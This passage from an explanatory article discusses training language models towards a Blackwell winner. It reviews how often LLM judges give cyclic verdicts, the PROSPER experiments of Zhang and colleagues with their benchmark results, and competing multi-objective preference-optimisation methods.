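The second term is a bigger problem because it contains C itself. Suppose that, for one 500-piece answer, the winner makes each piece 10 per cent more likely than the reference does. C is then at least 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20. Its logarithm is only 48, but ε would have to be below about 2 × 10^−21 for the second term to be less than 1.

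The convex theory also doesn't fully carry over to neural networks. V is concave in the probabilities that a policy gives to texts, but not in the parameters of the network that computes them, so adjusting the parameters can get stuck. The theory also assumes that any mixture of two available policies is available, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. The theorem avoids the first problem by assuming that the regression succeeds. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable for modern networks, and Gao and colleagues make the same case for REBEL, which needs a good fit only on average over the kind of texts sampled in training.

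The actual training departs from that assumption in two ways. It fits slopes estimated with M = 2, so part of the error would remain no matter how many prompts the designer added. It also uses only the pairs of responses with the largest estimated differences, while the theorem needs a good fit on average over all pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that using only these pairs gives better models.

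## Tests on language models and competing methods, 2025 and 2026

The case for using a Blackwell winner to train language models is that a judge's verdicts on several responses may form a cycle and the criteria for a good response may conflict. Several groups have measured how often judges' verdicts are cyclic, but only Zhang and colleagues have tested whether training towards a Blackwell winner produces better models.

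### How often judges' verdicts form a cycle

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's responses with those of one fixed model. For each set of three models, a judge compared their responses to each instruction in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from coin flips.

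Some of the cycles come from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the two responses swapped places. Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced cycles by 17 to 44 per cent for the stronger judge. Some cycles remained even on instructions where the order made no difference. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

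Newer judges can be less consistent than older ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which collects preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

The rate also depends on whether one counts triples or documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, one criterion at a time. On coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but between 33 and 50 per cent of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a document will often have a cycle even when few triples are cyclic. Four summaries make only four triples, so a training method that compares many responses to each prompt will encounter cycles much more often than one that compares a few.

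However, the frequency of cycles does not measure how much they matter. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 52 per cent of the time, any one of them falls only 0.02 short of the target of one half. Xu and colleagues found cycles concentrated among models of similar quality, where small margins are likely. When they averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Gupta and Kumar found that removing cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably bring the judges' rankings closer to people's rankings.

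### Errors or several points of view

*ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles as mistakes and aims to train better judges by removing cyclic preferences from their training data. If a judge's verdicts combine several consistent points of view, this could discard real disagreement between them.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices of seven language models. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks, such as deciding which joke was funnier or which person a runaway car should hit. Under the noise explanation, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as either of those wins occurs. The models violated this condition by more than chance allows in nearly every case, even when the researchers held the wording and the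 order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

A mixture of consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. Regenwetter and colleagues explained apparent cycles in people's choices the same way. The explanation does not always apply, because the fitted mixture reduced to one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models were also answering factual, aesthetic and moral questions, not judging other models' responses, so models used as judges may behave differently.

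A Blackwell winner is well defined whichever explanation is right, because it uses only the preference matrices. The explanation still affects whether to use one. Guarding against every rival response makes sense if the judge's preferences reflect what people want, but it can waste effort if a rival wins only because the judge made a mistake.

### Cycles on a single checklist item

Zhang and colleagues measured cycles in the preferences of their training judge, Qwen3-14B. They took 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of requirements, and generated several responses to each prompt with the model they planned to train. In one condition, the judge read the whole checklist and gave an overall verdict on each pair of responses. In the other, it compared the responses on each item separately.

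Cycles were common under both conditions once there were enough responses, but judging the items separately reduced them. An overall verdict has to combine the items, and combining several consistent rankings can create a cycle, as in the earlier example of the three universities. Separate verdicts avoid this source of cycles, but a judge can still be inconsistent on a single item.

The researchers also counted how often there was no Condorcet winner, which differs from how often there was a cycle. If three poor responses beat one another in a circle and a fourth beats all three, the verdicts contain a cycle, but the fourth response is a Condorcet winner and the obvious choice. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle, because every response loses to some other, and anyone who keeps moving from a response to one that beats it will eventually return to a response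 they have already seen. With ties, there may be neither a Condorcet winner nor a cycle, as can happen when two equally good responses are at the top.

Separate judging also reduced the share of cases without a Condorcet winner, but again not to zero. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because for the separate verdicts Zhang and colleagues calculated both rates for each item of each prompt, then averaged them. If 10 per cent of items had a cycle and every prompt had five items, as many as half of the prompts could have a cycle on at least one item, and a method that protects the weakest item would have to deal with all of those prompts.

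### The training experiments

Zhang and colleagues used PROSPER to train two small language models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The prompts came from WildChecklists, a dataset based on real conversations between people and chatbots. A larger model had written a separate checklist of criteria for each prompt.

The judge graded each pair of responses on each item from 0, if the second response was much better, to 4, if the first was much better. The researchers averaged ten judgements per pair, half of them with the order reversed, and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. The entries of their preference matrices are therefore strengths of preference, not win probabilities. For example, a response gets 0.75 if it is always slightly better than its rival, or if it is much better half the time and equal the other half. The mathematics still applies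 because opposite entries sum to 1.

Judging took up over 90 per cent of the computing. In each of the two rounds of training, it took about 50 hours on 16 processors for each model, compared with two hours on 16 processors to generate the responses and three hours on eight to update the model.

The main baseline was reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), introduced by Viswanathan and colleagues in 2025. It has a judge score each response by itself on every item, and combines the scores with weights that another language model chooses for the prompt. The researchers also tested two simplified versions of their own method:

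- The single-score version asks the judge for one overall verdict on the whole checklist, which removes the choice of the worst criterion.
- The fixed-opponent version trains the policy against the reference policy, which removes the choice of a difficult comparator.

They tested the results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general chat, with a different judge, gpt-5-mini. Both benchmarks have an adjusted score, which corrects for the judge's liking for long responses on AlpacaEval and for features of style on Arena-Hard. The 7-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

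| Model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 25.32 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| RLCF | 41.4 | 17.24 | 42.6 | 45.0 |
| Single score | 55.3 | 38.21 | 44.2 | 42.0 |
| Fixed opponent | 51.2 | 33.64 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| PROSPER | 55.4 | 37.61 | 49.2 | 46.1 |

Qwen3-14B, the judge used in training, also preferred PROSPER's responses on 500 new prompts, choosing them over the original model's about three quarters of the time and over the RLCF model's about two thirds of the time. This is good evidence that the training worked as an optimisation method, but weaker evidence that the responses improved, since a model can learn the peculiarities of its judge. The benchmark scores are more informative about improvement because they come from another judge.

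### How far the results support the method

PROSPER improved the original models. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 18 points on AlpacaEval, or 12 after the adjustment for length. It gained 6.8 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.9 after the adjustment for style, which suggests that much of that gain came from presentation. The smaller model kept most of its gain, rising from 20.6 to 26.0 before the style adjustment and from 19.6 to 24.6 after it.

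It is less clear that the game-theoretic parts of the method produced these gains. At 7 billion parameters, the single-score version matched PROSPER on AlpacaEval and was slightly ahead after the adjustment for length. PROSPER beat it by four to five points on Arena-Hard, but that benchmark was not an independent test. PROSPER trains only on pairs of responses with large estimated differences, and the researchers had used Arena-Hard scores to choose the cut-off for this filter. They do not mention tuning the cut-off separately for the simplified versions.

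The results for the 3-billion-parameter models are stronger evidence for keeping criteria separate. PROSPER scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, and the single-score version scored 24.7. After the adjustment for length, the scores were 20.94 and 7.4, which put the single-score version below the untrained model's 12.79. Using a single score made no difference at the other model size, so its effect may vary from one training run to another. The researchers list one random seed and give no margins of error. AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so a score near 50 can have a standard error of almost two points before allowing for differences between training runs.

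Choosing a difficult comparator seems to bring a smaller benefit. PROSPER beat the fixed-opponent version on all four measures at both sizes, by about one point on the smaller model and by 0.6 to 4.2 points on the larger one. The consistency is encouraging, though the four measures come from only two benchmarks. One would also expect a modest effect, because the method estimates the comparator from just two reference responses.

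The tests lack the most useful comparison, which would keep the same judge, prompts and training method but replace the lowest item score with the average. This would show whether protecting the worst criterion is better than averaging. The single-score version doesn't provide this comparison because its judge combines the items in an unknown way. RLCF does take a weighted average, but its judge scores responses one at a time, and at 7 billion parameters it also uses a different training algorithm. The RLCF model is also a weak baseline on the length-adjusted score, where it gets 17.24 and the untrained model gets 25.32.

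No experiment measures the guarantee that defines the concept. The judge's win rates are averages over checklist items, and an average can be high even when the score on one item is low, as in the example with two cycles. Zhang and colleagues could have reported the lowest item score for each prompt from the judgements they had already collected. A fuller test would also search for strong rival responses, because the guarantee must hold against even the strongest rival. AlpacaEval uses one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the opponent in turn, only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout.

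Training with PROSPER also slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two other tests. Its score fell from 71.16 to 69.50 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and from 68.42 to 65.97 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The fall on TruthfulQA is probably not specific to PROSPER, since RLCF ended with the same score and both simplified versions did slightly worse. The fall on IFEval is a bigger problem for a method that trains on lists of requirements, especially since the fixed-opponent version's score rose to 73.75.

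Letting the worst item always decide may also be a mistake. PROSPER treats "gives the correct answer" and "has a friendly tone" as equally important if both are on the checklist, so when tone is the weaker of the two, training on that prompt concentrates on tone. RLCF can give tone a low weight. PROSPER could do something similar by setting different thresholds for different items, but someone would have to choose those thresholds.

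### Methods that give each response a reward

Most competing methods rule out cycles by assuming that every response has a numerical reward on each objective, so the preferences on an objective always form a ranking. The remaining question is who decides how much each objective counts.

Some methods let the user choose the trade-off between objectives. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) represents each user by a set of weights on the objectives and looks for a small portfolio of models to serve many users. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that takes the weights as an input, so the user can change them without retraining. It also describes methods that need less compute, which train one expert model per objective and then either average the experts' parameters or mix their predictions for the next piece of text. These methods suit users who know what trade-off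 they want, whereas PROSPER suits cases where nobody can state the weights and gives users who do have a view no way to express it.

Other methods leave the decision to the designer. *Projection Optimization*, described earlier, measures the distance from a target set of rewards. Like the Blackwell winner, it uses a target, but it has no comparator, so a policy's result does not depend on which rival it faces. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Unlike most methods in this group, it works directly from pairwise preferences and does not need a reward for each response. A designer who wants to improve helpfulness while meeting a minimum standard of safety may find this more natural than treating both alike.

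Max-min methods fix the rule in advance, as PROSPER does. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward model for each group of people and trains the language model to raise the expected reward of the worst-off group. This requires a common scale for rewards. If one group's rewards run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, the second group will usually have the lower reward, whatever its members think of the responses. Win rates have the same scale on every criterion, but they don't measure how much each win matters.

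### Methods that allow cycles

A second family of methods keeps the pairwise comparisons. For cyclic majority preferences, the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the von Neumann winner, called the maximal lottery in voting theory, as a target for these methods. This approach handles disagreement between people, but it first merges their preferences into a single matrix, so it cannot protect a criterion that is outweighed in the merging.

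*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-player game of Munos and colleagues so that each policy competes against a group of opponents. But adding opponents does not add criteria, so a policy can do well against a varied group on overall quality and still have a serious weakness on one criterion.

The pessimistic method of Gupta and colleagues is mathematically closer to PROSPER, but its adversary exploits gaps in the data, so the adversary should have fewer choices as more data is collected. PROSPER's adversary chooses among real criteria, and more data will not remove a conflict between them.

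Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, add attitudes to risk to the game of Munos and colleagues. Suppose one response wins 60 per cent of the time against every opponent, while another wins 90 per cent against half of them and 30 per cent against the rest. The two rank equally in the original game because their average win rates are the same. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure, a formula from finance that gives bad results extra weight, and the designer chooses the formula. They prove that a single policy can still reach the equilibrium by playing against itself. In their experiments, allowing for risk improved safety with no statistically significant loss in the overall win rate.

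The framework of Horwitz and colleagues can also apply a risk measure across groups, such as annotators or types of harm, and one could use criteria as the groups. The result would still differ from a Blackwell winner, because the framework applies the risk measure to each response before averaging over the policy's possible responses. In an earlier example, A scored (0.9, 0.3) against C and B scored (0.3, 0.9), so an even mixture of A and B scored 0.6 on both criteria. In this framework, if the measure counts only the worst criterion, A and B each get 0.3 against C, and so does any mixture of them.

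Which order is better depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks one question sees only A or B, so the other response can't make up for a weakness in the one they receive. A risk measure on each response protects them better. Someone who uses the model every day may care more about the balance over many responses, which the Blackwell winner protects.

Zhang and colleagues did not test PROSPER against any of these methods, though they note that their fixed-opponent version corresponds to a bound like the one Gupta and colleagues use. No one else appears to have used, tested or criticised the Blackwell winner in print since the PROSPER paper came out in February 2026. Paxton's April 2026 survey of Blackwell's influence on AI lists training on several objectives among the applications of the 1956 theorem, but its table of applications does not include the Blackwell winner.
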